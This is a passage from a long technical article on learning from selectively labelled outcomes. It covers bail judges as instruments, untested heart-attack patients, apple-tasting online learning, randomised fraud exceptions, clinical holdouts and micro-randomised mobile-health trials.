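In the Dane County trial, by contrast, a formula alone often did worse than the judge. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because the Dane County formula recommended bail more often than judges set it, while the New York model and judges were compared at the same release rate. The New York model could also use far more detailed patterns in a defendant's record. Neither study shows that algorithms in general are better or worse than judges.

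### Using the judge as an instrument

Contraction evaluates an existing model. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between decision-makers to train a new one. They treat the judge as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. It must meet three conditions:

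- Judges differ in how likely they are to release people with the same file.
- Among people with the same file, the choice of judge is unrelated to hidden risk.
- The judge affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to release the person.

Suppose the 1,000 defendants before each judge in the earlier table all have identical files. The lenient judge releases 200 more people than the stricter one and sees 40 more failures. The extra people therefore fail at a rate of

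(90 − 50) / (900 − 700) = 20%,

provided that the lenient judge would also release everyone whom the stricter one would. This is new information about people the stricter judge detains, because only 50 of the 700 people that judge released, or about 7%, failed.

Chen and colleagues show that 20% is the right failure rate for everyone with that file exactly when moving a case to a more lenient judge raises the chance of release by an amount that is uncorrelated with the person's hidden risk. This condition fails if lenient judges are lenient mainly toward people who seem fairly safe.

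The assumption cannot hold in this example. A 20% failure rate means 200 failures per 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge saw 90, so the other 110 would have to come from the 100 people that judge detained. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong. Judges who detain people in rough order of perceived risk will normally violate those conditions.

When the assumption fails, worst-case bounds still apply. The lenient judge's cases put the overall failure rate between 9% and 19%. The stricter judge's cases put it between 5% and 35%, which doesn't narrow the range further. Chen and colleagues calculate the narrowest range that the data allow for each kind of case, then train a model to keep its error low even in the worst case within those ranges. Their method can handle many decision-makers and more than two possible outcomes.

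The third condition deserves more suspicion than it gets, because a person's outcome after release may depend on which judge released them. Chen and colleagues argue that the condition holds automatically, since the recorded outcome is the true one whenever a person is released. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that a cash deposit gives a defendant a reason to come back to court. If strict judges also set higher deposits, the same person might return after release by a strict judge and flee after release by a lenient one, so there would be no single "outcome if released" for that person.

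### Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone

Extrapolation is another way to get a single answer. Suppose a third judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and sees 68 failures. Going from 700 releases to 800 adds 18 failures, and going from 800 to 900 adds 22. If the increase keeps growing by 4, releasing the last 100 defendants would add 26. A judge who released everyone would then see 116 failures, a rate of 11.6%.

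The estimate is plausible and within the range of 9% to 19%, but no judge has released those last 100 people. If lenient judges detain only people who have announced that they will flee, nearly all 100 would fail and the rate would be close to 19%. Extrapolation is safer when the most lenient judges release almost everyone, because the trend doesn't have to be extended as far. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges still detained 17% of defendants.

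Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the assignment of New York bail judges to correct algorithms' predictions for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Their main concern is discrimination, which they say occurs when the information an algorithm uses differs systematically between groups, even among people who would behave the same way if released. For example, Black defendants might have longer arrest records than white defendants who are equally likely to return to court. Measuring this discrimination requires estimating how everyone in each group would behave if released, including those whom judges detained. Arnold and colleagues report that their corrected algorithms remove this discrimination and predict more accurately. The quality of the correction depends on how accurate the estimate is for people whom hardly any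 judge releases.

### Patients whom doctors did not test

In medicine, the choice that reveals the outcome is often the choice to order a test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studies how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, defined as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Its data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked US hospital from 2010 to 2015.

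Confirming a blockage takes catheterization, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries and x-rays them. No test available in the emergency department can confirm one. Doctors sometimes order a stress test first, to see how the heart copes with exertion. Both tests cost thousands of dollars or more, and catheterization can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Doctors ordered at least one of the two in 3% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had surgery or received a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. By that measure, 14.6% of tested patients were positive.

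They trained a model to predict a positive test from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, and applied it to the quarter of patients they had held out of training. They used the model only to pick out groups of patients and then looked at what had happened to those patients, rather than assuming the model was right when it disagreed with a doctor.

Wasteful testing was easy to find this way because tested patients have results. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% were positive, and testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. In the highest-risk fifth, 43% were positive, and the cost was $46,017. The researchers concluded that 62% of tests were not worth doing at a limit of $150,000 per year of life. The hospital could not have seen this from its average cost of $89,714, which was below that limit.

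Missed patients were harder to find. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients whose predicted risk was as high as the top fifth's, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest.

### Why the researchers would not guess the results

The simplest approach would have been to assume that each untested patient would have had the result the model predicted. In the test group, doctors had found 266 positive patients. The model's predictions implied another 2,738 among high-risk patients whom nobody had tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered it implausible that the number could be ten times as high, and found direct evidence that the predictions were too high.

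The evidence came from electrocardiograms (ECGs), quick recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors look at ECGs when they decide whom to test, but the main model did not use them because many patients never had one. Among patients who did, several ECG features predicted both who would be tested and who would test positive. The ECG was therefore an unobserved confounder for the main model, and the researchers could measure its effect by adding it to the model.

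When they did, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for all the untested patients whom the model had rated as highest risk. The model was trained on patients whose doctors were worried enough to test them, so it overestimated the risk of patients with more reassuring ECGs. This is the reverse of the error in the bail example, where a model trained on people who had reassured a judge underestimated the risk of those who had not.

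Adding the ECG does not solve the problem, because doctors also see x-rays, hear patients describe their symptoms and notice how ill they look. A better model would still lack some of this information, and nobody could tell how far off its guesses about untested patients were. Kleinberg and colleagues did guess the missing outcomes in their simulation, but they could limit the resulting error because lenient judges released most defendants. By contrast, even doctors on the hospital's highest-testing shifts tested only about a third of the riskiest patients.

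### Later events as evidence

An untreated blockage often does visible harm within weeks, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and newly diagnosed heart damage in the 30 days after each visit. They confirmed the heart damage with blood tests to avoid inflating the count by relying on billing codes alone. Deaths came from government records, but they could see the other events only if the patient returned to the same health system, so the true rates were probably higher.

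If doctors had skipped the test because they knew a patient was safe, few untested patients should have had an event. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of an event within 30 days is 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so the hospital had no reason to test everyone. But the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. Together, these groups made up 0.9% of untested patients.

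These events show that the patients were not safe as a group, which contradicts the claim that doctors knew they were. The events cannot replace the missing test results, because a patient can die of something else and a blockage can pass without an event that the hospital records.

Doctors might still have recognized the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. The researchers had already excluded patients over 79, those with a poor prognosis, and untested patients whose records showed that someone had suspected heart damage. They also looked at patients who had not had an ECG, because a doctor who suspects a blockage will order at least that test, even for a patient who could not survive surgery. Among high-risk untested patients, 27.4% had not had an ECG, and their event rate was 4.3%, compared with 7.5% for all high-risk untested patients. The lower rate suggests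 that doctors had information the model lacked, but 4.3% is still more than twice the guideline's threshold.

### Shifts that test more

High event rates show that these patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between shifts. The first staff to see a patient are mostly triage nurses, and what they notice and pass on can affect whether a doctor orders a test. A patient who arrives at 7 p.m. on one Monday may therefore be more likely to be tested than a similar patient who arrives at the same time a week later, when different staff are on duty.

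The researchers measured each shift's testing rate from its other patients, so that a patient's own test could not affect the figure. They accounted for the hour, day, week and year. On average, arriving during a higher-testing shift made no detectable difference to a patient's health over the next year. Someone looking only at that average would conclude that the hospital could safely test less.

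For high-risk patients, however, more testing went with fewer deaths. The researchers estimated that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the quarter of shifts that tested most would reduce their death rate within a year by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 7.7%, or by about a third. The evidence was weaker for later heart attacks and rhythm problems, where the link between risk and benefit was significant only at the 10% level.

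These estimates assume that the shift affects patients' health only through testing. A more alert team might also notice other problems or give drugs sooner. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped all patients, and they saw gains only among those at high risk of a blockage. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, since good care of any kind may help the sickest patients most. Patients were similar across shifts, and their predicted risk differed too little on higher-testing shifts to explain much.

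Low-testing shifts cut tests for high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones, which was not a sensible way to save money. Between the highest-testing quarter of shifts and the lowest, the share of patients tested fell from 3.0% to 0.4% in the lowest-risk group and from 32.3% to 5.8% in the highest-risk group. New York's stricter judges similarly took their extra detentions from across the whole range of risk. In both places, telling lenient or high-testing staff to copy their stricter colleagues would also spread those colleagues' mistakes.

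Doctors seem to have missed high-risk patients partly because they relied on too few signs. The model that best predicted whom they tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who tested positive used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits again showed both wasteful testing and high-risk patients whom doctors had missed. The researchers could not repeat the comparison of shifts there because insurance claims do not record when a patient arrived.

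Even on the shifts that tested the most, about two-thirds of the riskiest patients were not tested. If some kinds of patients are not tested on any shift, comparing shifts cannot show whether testing would help them. Similarly, comparing judges cannot show how defendants whom every judge would detain would behave if released.

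## Learning online when only one decision gives feedback

Most of the methods described so far start from records of past decisions. A lender that updates its estimates after every loan has to learn from records it is still creating. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, named this problem apple tasting. A taster goes through apples one at a time and must either taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the taster finds out only about the apples they taste.

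Apple tasting resembles the better-known *bandit* problem, in which a gambler learns only the payoff of the slot machine they played. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) explains that the two differ because accepting a case in apple tasting reveals how both decisions would have turned out, while rejecting it reveals neither. For example, a lender that grants a loan finds out whether refusing it would have been better.

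### The refusal trap

The simplest online learner is *greedy*, meaning it always takes the decision that looks best on the evidence so far. For example, a lender that gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default breaks even when 5/6 of borrowers repay. A new group of applicants would repay 90% of loans, so lending to them earns 4 per loan on average. The lender makes three trial loans, then continues only while the group's recorded repayment rate is at least 5/6.

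If one of the three borrowers defaults, the recorded rate is 2/3 and lending stops. With no new loans, the rate stays at 2/3 permanently, and every later refusal forgoes an expected 4 units. The chance of at least one default in three loans is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A first default on the fourth or fifth loan also pulls the rate below 5/6, which raises the chance of abandoning the group to 41%. Over an unlimited run of applicants, a greedy lender has a 5/9 chance of giving up on these profitable customers.

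The opposite error, continuing to lend to a group that repays too rarely, corrects itself because every further loan adds evidence. Suppose another group repays only 70% of loans, so the lender loses 8 units per loan on average. There is a 34% chance that all three trial borrowers repay and the lender wrongly continues. The lender then makes six or seven more loans on average, losing about 52 units, before the recorded repayment rate falls below 5/6. Wrongly refusing the good group costs more than that by the 14th refusal, and the cost grows with each further refusal.

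Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a greedy statistical model can fall into the same trap even if it starts with a random sample of everyone. In their example, one case in ten belongs to a type that shares no features with the rest, and accepting this type is only slightly better than rejecting it. There is then a substantial chance that random error in the starting sample puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cutoff. The model stops accepting that type, and outcomes from the other nine-tenths of cases can't correct it. Jiang and colleagues warn that this can happen to a minority group whose features overlap little with the majority's. (Police patrols can create a related loop, because officers mostly discover crime where they patrol.)

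### Three rates of making mistakes

Researchers compare online learners by how their errors accumulate over T cases, or rounds. In the noise-free setting, one rule from a known list classifies every case correctly, and the learner has to find out which. The usual measure is the expected number of mistakes in the worst case, when an adversary picks the hardest possible cases.

With noise, no rule is perfect, so the measure is *regret*, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best single rule on the list, chosen with hindsight. A lender can measure regret in money, as the profit it forgoes by not using the best rule. In the refusal trap, regret rises by 4 with each applicant, so it grows in proportion to T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per applicant approaches zero. The learner can't calculate its own regret while learning, because it never sees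 which rejections were wrong.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Apple Tasting* that, in the noise-free setting, expected mistakes can only stay below a constant, grow as the square root of T, or grow in proportion to T.

The number of mistakes stays below a constant if, for example, every variety of apple is good except one. The learner tastes everything until the first rotten apple identifies the bad variety, so it makes at most one mistake. The number is also bounded if the correct rule is on a finite list. Suppose the learner accepts a case whenever at least one remaining rule classifies it as good. It then never rejects a good case, and each bad case it accepts eliminates at least one rule. With 20 rules, it makes at most 19 mistakes.

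Now suppose that only one variety is good, among an unlimited number. A learner that tastes every new variety will make a mistake almost every time, and one that tastes nothing will make a mistake whenever the good variety appears. A compromise is to taste a variety only after discarding it r times. Among T apples, at most T/r varieties can appear that often, so the learner tastes at most T/r rotten apples. It also discards at most r good ones. For 10,000 apples, the limits are:

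| Discards before tasting (r) | Rotten apples tasted | Good apples discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The total, T/r + r, is smallest when r is the square root of T. If the learner were also told whether each discarded apple was good, it would make only one mistake, because the first good apple it discarded would identify the variety.

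No learner can do much better than √T mistakes in T rounds. An adversary can present the same variety √T times in a row. If the learner is likely to taste it during that run, the adversary makes the variety rotten and moves on to another. There is room for √T such runs, and the learner is likely to make a mistake in each. If the learner is unlikely to taste it, the adversary makes it the good variety, and the learner probably makes √T mistakes in that run alone.

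Mistakes grow in proportion to T when the list of rules is too rich for past cases to determine the right decision in the next one. Suppose that everyone above some exact credit score repays, everyone below it defaults, and scores can have any number of decimal places. An adversary can keep presenting applicants in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie, and about half of the learner's decisions will be wrong, even with full feedback. Real applicants do not arrive in an order chosen to cause mistakes. Whole-number scores also allow only a finite number of cutoffs, so the number of mistakes has a limit that does not depend on T.

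Raman and colleagues use a number W, which they call the *effective width*, to determine which rate applies. W − 1 is the number of wrongful rejections that a learner with full feedback must risk to keep its wrongful acceptances below a fixed limit. W − 1 is 0 when one variety is bad and 1 when one variety is good. If W is at least 2 but finite, expected mistakes eventually grow roughly as √((W − 1)T).

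One-sided feedback has much less effect on how fast regret grows when there is noise. Even a learner with full feedback then has regret that grows as √T in the worst case. Raman and colleagues show that a learner with one-sided feedback can come within a factor of about √(log T) of this, if full feedback would have limited its mistakes to a constant in the noise-free setting. The loan example is noisy because some members of a good group default. The greedy lender's regret is proportional to T because of how it decides, and a better method could avoid this.

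### Accepting some cases at random

Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert a learner designed for full feedback into one for apple tasting. Suppose the original learner wrongly accepts at most M₊ cases and wrongly rejects at most M₋. When the original learner would reject a case, the converted learner accepts it anyway with probability √(M₋/T). The converted learner updates only on the cases it accepts.

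If M₋ is 4 and T is 10,000, that probability is 2%. The random acceptances add at most about 200 mistakes. The original learner may need feedback on about four wrongful rejections before it makes no more mistakes. Detecting each one takes about 50 attempts, which adds roughly another 200 mistakes. In general, expected mistakes are at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋). The square root again comes from balancing wasted acceptances against undetected wrongful rejections. Accepting a fixed share of rejected cases forever would produce mistakes in proportion to T.

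For noisy outcomes, Raman and colleagues give each rule a weight that falls as its errors accumulate. The learner follows the weighted advice but accepts each case with at least a small probability, about 1.1% for ten rules and 10,000 cases. It divides each observed error by the probability of acceptance, as in inverse propensity weighting.

Random acceptance does not always improve results. Jiang and colleagues cite Sculley's work on spam filtering, which found that a simple greedy filter did better than Helmbold and colleagues' method. A likely reason is that emails share many words, so the messages a filter delivers also provide evidence about those it blocks. The greedy method fails on types of cases that share little with those the learner accepts.

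Some people also object to deciding important cases by chance. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, in the noise-free setting, whenever a randomized learner can keep its mistakes growing more slowly than T, a deterministic one can too. For some lists of rules, the deterministic learner may make about √(log T) times as many mistakes.

### Giving uncertain cases the benefit of the doubt

An *upper confidence bound* is the top of the range of values that are plausible given the data. A learner that uses it accepts a case when

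estimated value + margin for uncertainty > cutoff.

This is the opposite of pessimism. It suits a learner that can collect more data, because accepting an uncertain case produces evidence that shrinks the margin.

Suppose the lender uses a margin of 0.5/√n after n loans to a group. After three loans and one default, the estimate is 0.67 and the margin is 0.29. Their sum, 0.96, is above the cutoff of 0.83, so the lender continues lending. This margin reduces the chance of ever abandoning the group that repays 90% from 56% to about 11%. But it costs the lender money when a group is bad. A group with a recorded repayment rate of 70% stays above the cutoff until its 15th loan, by which time the lender can expect to have lost about 120.

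Jiang and colleagues extend this idea to cases with many features. Their margin for a case is proportional to

√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where x lists the features of the case and A is a matrix that summarizes the features of all the cases accepted so far. The margin is small if the learner has accepted many similar cases and large if it has accepted few. For a group with nothing in common with the others, it shrinks like 1/√n, as in the loan example. A minority group that the model has rarely accepted therefore gets a larger margin without anyone having to identify it as a minority.

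They compare this with a passive learner, which accepts everyone for a while, fits a model once and never updates it. To bring the average loss per round down to ε, the passive learner may need on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, while their method needs about 1/ε². Under these guarantees, reducing the loss to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds with the passive learner and about 100 times as many with their method. In experiments on standard data sets, their method outperformed several baselines widely used in practice. The guarantee assumes that the model has the right mathematical form, which a learner can't easily check for kinds of cases it seldom accepts.

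### A threshold that tightens with evidence

A lender should accept larger losses to learn about a group when more of its members will apply later. Suppose a new group is equally likely to be one in which everyone repays or one in which half do. On average 75% repay, so a single loan loses an expected 5, and a greedy lender refuses. Suppose the lender instead lends until the first default. If everyone repays, it earns 10 per applicant. If half repay, it makes two loans and loses 40 on average. With 100 applicants to come, the expected gain is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 40 = 480. Trying the group is worthwhile if at least four applicants are still to come.

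Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a group whose members all look alike. The lender's knowledge consists of two numbers, the count of outcomes n and the estimated repayment rate p. The value of being in that position is

V(n, p) = the larger of 0 and [p − c + γ × expected V after the next outcome].

Here c is the break-even rate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later profits count for less. Payoffs are in units of 60, so a repaid loan earns 1/6 and a default loses 5/6. The 0 is the value of refusing. Lending gives the immediate expected profit, p − c, plus the value of a better-informed position. A computer can solve the equation backward from a large n, where p is almost exact. Wei's program did this for 1,000 outcomes in less than a second on a laptop.

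The best policy is a threshold that starts below the break-even rate and rises toward it as outcomes accumulate. An estimate of 75% may justify another loan after four outcomes but not after 400, because by then there is little left to learn. The policy involves no randomness.

This lender can still abandon a good group. Once refusing is the best choice, the lender sees no new outcomes and so refuses that group from then on. Unlike the greedy lender, it stops only when the expected cost of learning more exceeds the discounted benefit. Wei proves that if later profits count as much as early ones and applicants keep coming forever, the lender should always keep some chance of accepting, because any finite cost of learning is negligible beside an unlimited future. This result offers little practical guidance, since accepting everyone also satisfies it.

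Wei points out that the tightening threshold creates a "sequence unfairness". Two applicants with the same file can get different decisions because one applied earlier, when the lender knew less about the group and approved more readily. The method also needs a separate calculation for each combination of features, which is practical only when there are few combinations.

### Richer features and known probabilities

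*Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) offers two methods for cases with many features. One accepts whenever the confidence interval for a case includes the cutoff, and otherwise follows its best estimate. This is equivalent to using an upper confidence bound. The paper's new result is that regret grows only as the square of log T if no case lies within some fixed distance of the cutoff. This growth is eventually far slower than √T.

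The other method works with any prediction model that learns well from a stream of data. It usually takes the decision with the lower estimated loss, but takes the other with probability

1/(2 + k × gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two estimated losses and k is a setting that grows with T. If k is 100, the method accepts 25% of the cases for which acceptance looks worse by 0.02, and about 2% of those for which it looks worse by 0.5. It therefore experiments most where a mistake would be cheap.

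The method computes these propensities itself, so they are known exactly, and they are never zero, which makes later off-policy evaluation possible. The paper presents this as an advantage over methods that sometimes give a decision zero probability. But the method also rejects some cases at random when acceptance looks better. These random rejections seem to increase losses without adding evidence, because a rejection gives no feedback, while an acceptance shows how both decisions would have turned out.

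The paper tests both methods on queries to language models. A small model answers each query, and the system decides whether to also call a larger, more expensive one. It must call the larger model to learn whether the two answers differ. The first method achieved a good balance between accuracy and the number of calls. The comparisons were with always using one model and with choosing at random, not with a greedy learner, so the test does not show how much the deliberate exploration helped.

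### Choosing which case to examine next

A company with a stack of job applications can choose whom to interview first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that see all n cases at the start and pick their order. In the noise-free setting, it finds four possible growth rates for the number of mistakes instead of three: the number stays below a constant, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n.

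A learner that can choose the order of its cases can sometimes make far fewer mistakes. In the example of the exact credit score, the lender can start with the highest-scoring applicants, lend until the first default, and refuse everyone after that. It then makes one mistake instead of being wrong about half the time. But choosing the order does little for the learner looking for one good variety among an unlimited number, whose mistakes still grow roughly as √n.

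Devale and colleagues' main method, Prune-and-Eat, repeats two steps:

1. The learner drops every rule that classifies only a few of the remaining cases as good. If one of those rules is correct, rejecting all the remaining cases will cost few mistakes.
2. It accepts the case that the largest share of surviving rules classifies as good. If the case turns out to be bad, all of those rules are wrong and the learner eliminates them.

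When no rules survive, the learner rejects everything that remains. Each wrongful acceptance removes a sizable share of the rules, so the learner can't make many such mistakes. The method suits a batch of applications better than a stream, because the lender chooses the order in which it reviews them and an applicant who needs an answer today can't wait for their turn.

### When applicants adapt

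The methods so far assume that an applicant's features do not depend on the decision rule. In practice, people learn what lenders and employers look for. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) mentions guides to raising a credit score quickly and job seekers who hide keywords in white text on their résumés. In its model, each applicant knows the current rule and can change their features by a limited amount, but the change does not affect how well they would repay or perform.

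Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true score of at least 620, and anyone can raise the score the bank sees by up to 20 points. The bank can set the cutoff at 640. Applicants with true scores from 620 to 640 will then raise their scores to exactly 640, and those below 620 can't reach it. The bank accepts the right people if everyone makes the effort, but it refuses an applicant with a true score of 630 who doesn't know how to raise it.

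The bank also has to learn how scores relate to repayment, but some of its data is unreliable because borrowers can change their scores. A borrower who shows a score of exactly 640 could have a true score anywhere from 620 to 640, while one who shows 660 had no reason to change it. Harris and colleagues' main method therefore learns only from borrowers who are clearly above the cutoff. This means it loses the evidence closest to the cutoff, as well as the outcomes of everyone the bank refuses.

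With enough variety among applicants, regret still grows roughly as √T, but it is also multiplied by about (1 − δ)⁻ᵈ. The number of features is d, and δ measures how far applicants can change them, on a scale where the features have length 1. With ten features and a δ of 0.5, the factor is 1,024.

A cruder method avoids that factor. The lender accepts everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to adapt, then fits a rule that allows for later adaptation. The method's regret starts much lower but grows faster, roughly as d × T^(2/3). Ignoring the remaining constants and logarithms, it has the better guarantee in this example until about a trillion people have applied. Harris and colleagues also combine the two methods for lenders that don't know how many applicants to expect.

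If an adversary chooses the applicants, the guarantee is much weaker. With ten features, regret may grow as T^(11/12), which is nearly proportional to T, and computation grows exponentially.

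## Randomised exceptions to the usual decision

Many systems apply a fixed rule for months rather than learning after each case. A simple way for their operators to find out what the rule gets wrong is to do the opposite of what it recommends in a small, random share of cases. The operators record the probability of each exception and later use it to weight the results. If every case has some chance of an exception, overlap holds. Because the exceptions are chosen purely at random, no unobserved confounder can influence which outcomes are seen.

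### Letting through one blocked payment in twenty

In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe applied this method to fraud. In the talk's example, a company trains a model on past payments and blocks every charge with a risk score above 50. A year later it trains a new model the same way, and the new one does much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, whose blocking removed much of the fraud from the new training data, though fraudsters may also have changed their methods. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Manapat adds that a new model trained on such data will be biased toward the kinds of fraud the old one missed.

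The remedy is to let through a random 5% of the charges that the rule would block. Cardholders may take two months to dispute a charge, but after that the company knows which ones were fraudulent. Manapat gives these invented figures for 1,000,000 charges:

| | Below 50 | Above 50, let through | Above 50, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 900,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | unknown |
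| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | unknown |

*Precision* is the share of charges above the threshold that are fraudulent, which is 4,000/5,000, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of all fraud that scores above the threshold. Each charge above the threshold that was let through counts as 20, so the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds below the threshold gives 90,000, and recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, the company would count 4,000 frauds out of 14,000 and calculate recall as 29%.

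The same weights correct the training data. If the company blocked every charge above 50, only 1.1% of its recorded charges would be fraudulent. Including the exceptions without weights raises the share to 1.5%. Counting each exception 20 times, whether or not it was fraudulent, raises it to 9%, the same as if the company had blocked nothing. The company can also test any number of new models and thresholds on these records, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

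The exceptions increase the number of frauds that get through from 10,000 to 14,000. A company that only wants to monitor precision could make far fewer exceptions. With 5,000, the estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 1 percentage point, and with 500 it would be accurate to within about 3.5 points.

### Fewer exceptions among the riskiest charges

Letting through 5% of everything above the threshold wastes money on charges that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends a probability that falls as the score rises, so that most exceptions are close calls. The estimate stays unbiased if each charge is weighted by 1 divided by its own probability. Suppose the 100,000 charges above the threshold divide as follows:

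| Score | Charges | Frauds | Let through | Frauds let through | Weight | Weighted frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 40,000 | 24,000 | 8% | 1,920 | 12.5 | 24,000 |
| 70 to 90 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 4% | 1,080 | 25 | 27,000 |
| 90 to 100 | 30,000 | 29,000 | 2% | 580 | 50 | 29,000 |

The company still lets through 5,000 charges, and the weighted frauds still add up to 80,000, but only 3,580 frauds get through instead of 4,000. If the company just adds up the weights, the typical error in its estimate rises from about 1,200 frauds to about 1,500. Under either plan, it can reduce the error to about 500 by estimating the fraud rate in each band and multiplying by the known number of charges in that band.

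The probability of an exception can never be zero, or overlap fails, and very small probabilities produce extreme weights. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures fluctuated. If a company lets through one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring charges, that charge has a weight of 10,000, and the estimate shifts when it enters or leaves the window.

Repeated attempts are another difficulty. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being let through, at least one would get through about 40% of the time. The attempts also don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Manapat therefore suggests making one random choice for the whole payment session.

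### Random holdouts

A *random holdout* is a group of people, chosen by chance, who never go through the decision system. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so a model retrained on these women's records would underestimate the danger. Nobody calculates a score for women in the holdout, and doctors treat them according to the best practice available without one. Developers train the next version of the score only on the holdout's records. They can't use women who had a score but received no aspirin instead, because doctors left those women untreated partly on the basis of the score.

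A large holdout denies many women the benefit of the score, while a small one makes the next score less accurate for everyone else. If n of N women are in the holdout, the total cost is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a woman without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a woman whose score comes from n records. Suppose there are 10,000 women, and going without a score causes one extra bad outcome per 100 women. Errors in a score trained on n women cause 1/n extra bad outcomes per woman.

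| Women held out | Extra harm without a score | Extra harm from errors in the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1 | 51 |

The best holdout size here is 1,000 women, or 10%. It grows with the square root of the population, so for a million women it would be 10,000, or 1%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, when true risks drift over time, the loss under the usual alternatives grows at least in proportion to the population N, but only as N^(2/3) with a holdout and frequent enough updates.

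### Sampling silence

An app that reminds people to exercise can always send another message, so its designers need evidence about what happens when it stays silent. In a *micro-randomized trial*, the app randomly sends a prompt or stays silent at each of many decision points, often hundreds per person. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that frequent prompts do hidden harm by irritating people, who may stop noticing them or abandon the app.

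The main example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Its first trial lasted 42 days, with five decision points a day, around commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. At each one the app suggested a walk with probability 0.3, suggested a minute or two of movement with probability 0.3, or sent nothing with probability 0.4. The designers wanted people to see about two suggestions a day. A pilot showed that people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket, so the designers raised the average number sent to three.

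The trial measured steps over the next 30 minutes. The researchers thought 15 minutes might be too short for people to act on a suggestion, and that an hour would include too much unrelated walking. The app never sent a suggestion when someone seemed to be driving or was already walking, so the trial can't show what effect one would have at those times.

The trial enrolled 44 adults. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that 37 completed it, with 7,770 possible decision points between them. When no suggestion was sent, people took an average of 253 steps in the next half hour. Sending a suggestion of either kind added 35 steps on average, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59, while suggestions of brief movement had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial,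 a walking suggestion added 271 steps, so its effect must have faded considerably.

These results describe one silent moment in a day that usually contained several prompts. They do not show what would happen if the app never sent any. With five decision points and a 0.4 chance of silence at each, only about 1% of days would be completely silent. Estimating the value of permanent silence from these data would therefore involve extreme weights, as with the policy of never treating sepsis patients. Qian and colleagues also note that someone who walks after a prompt may walk less later in the day.

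In later versions of HeartSteps, a learning algorithm sets the probability of each suggestion from the person's current situation and past responses (*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, 2026). The second and third versions kept this probability away from 0 and 1 so that researchers could use the records to estimate effects and design the next version (*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026). The ADAPT trial, which tests HeartSteps on cardiac rehabilitation patients for about three months, uses a fixed probability again, with a 0.5 chance of an activity suggestion twice a day (*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, 2026).

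A much larger trial found no immediate benefit from prompts. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 187,517 decision points from 287 people with high blood pressure, over up to six months. At each point, the app had a 25% chance of sending a message about exercise or diet. Exercise messages raised the step count over the next hour by an estimated 1% (95% interval −2% to 4%). Diet messages did not increase the number of lower-sodium foods people reported choosing over the next day, but they nearly doubled use of the app within the hour.

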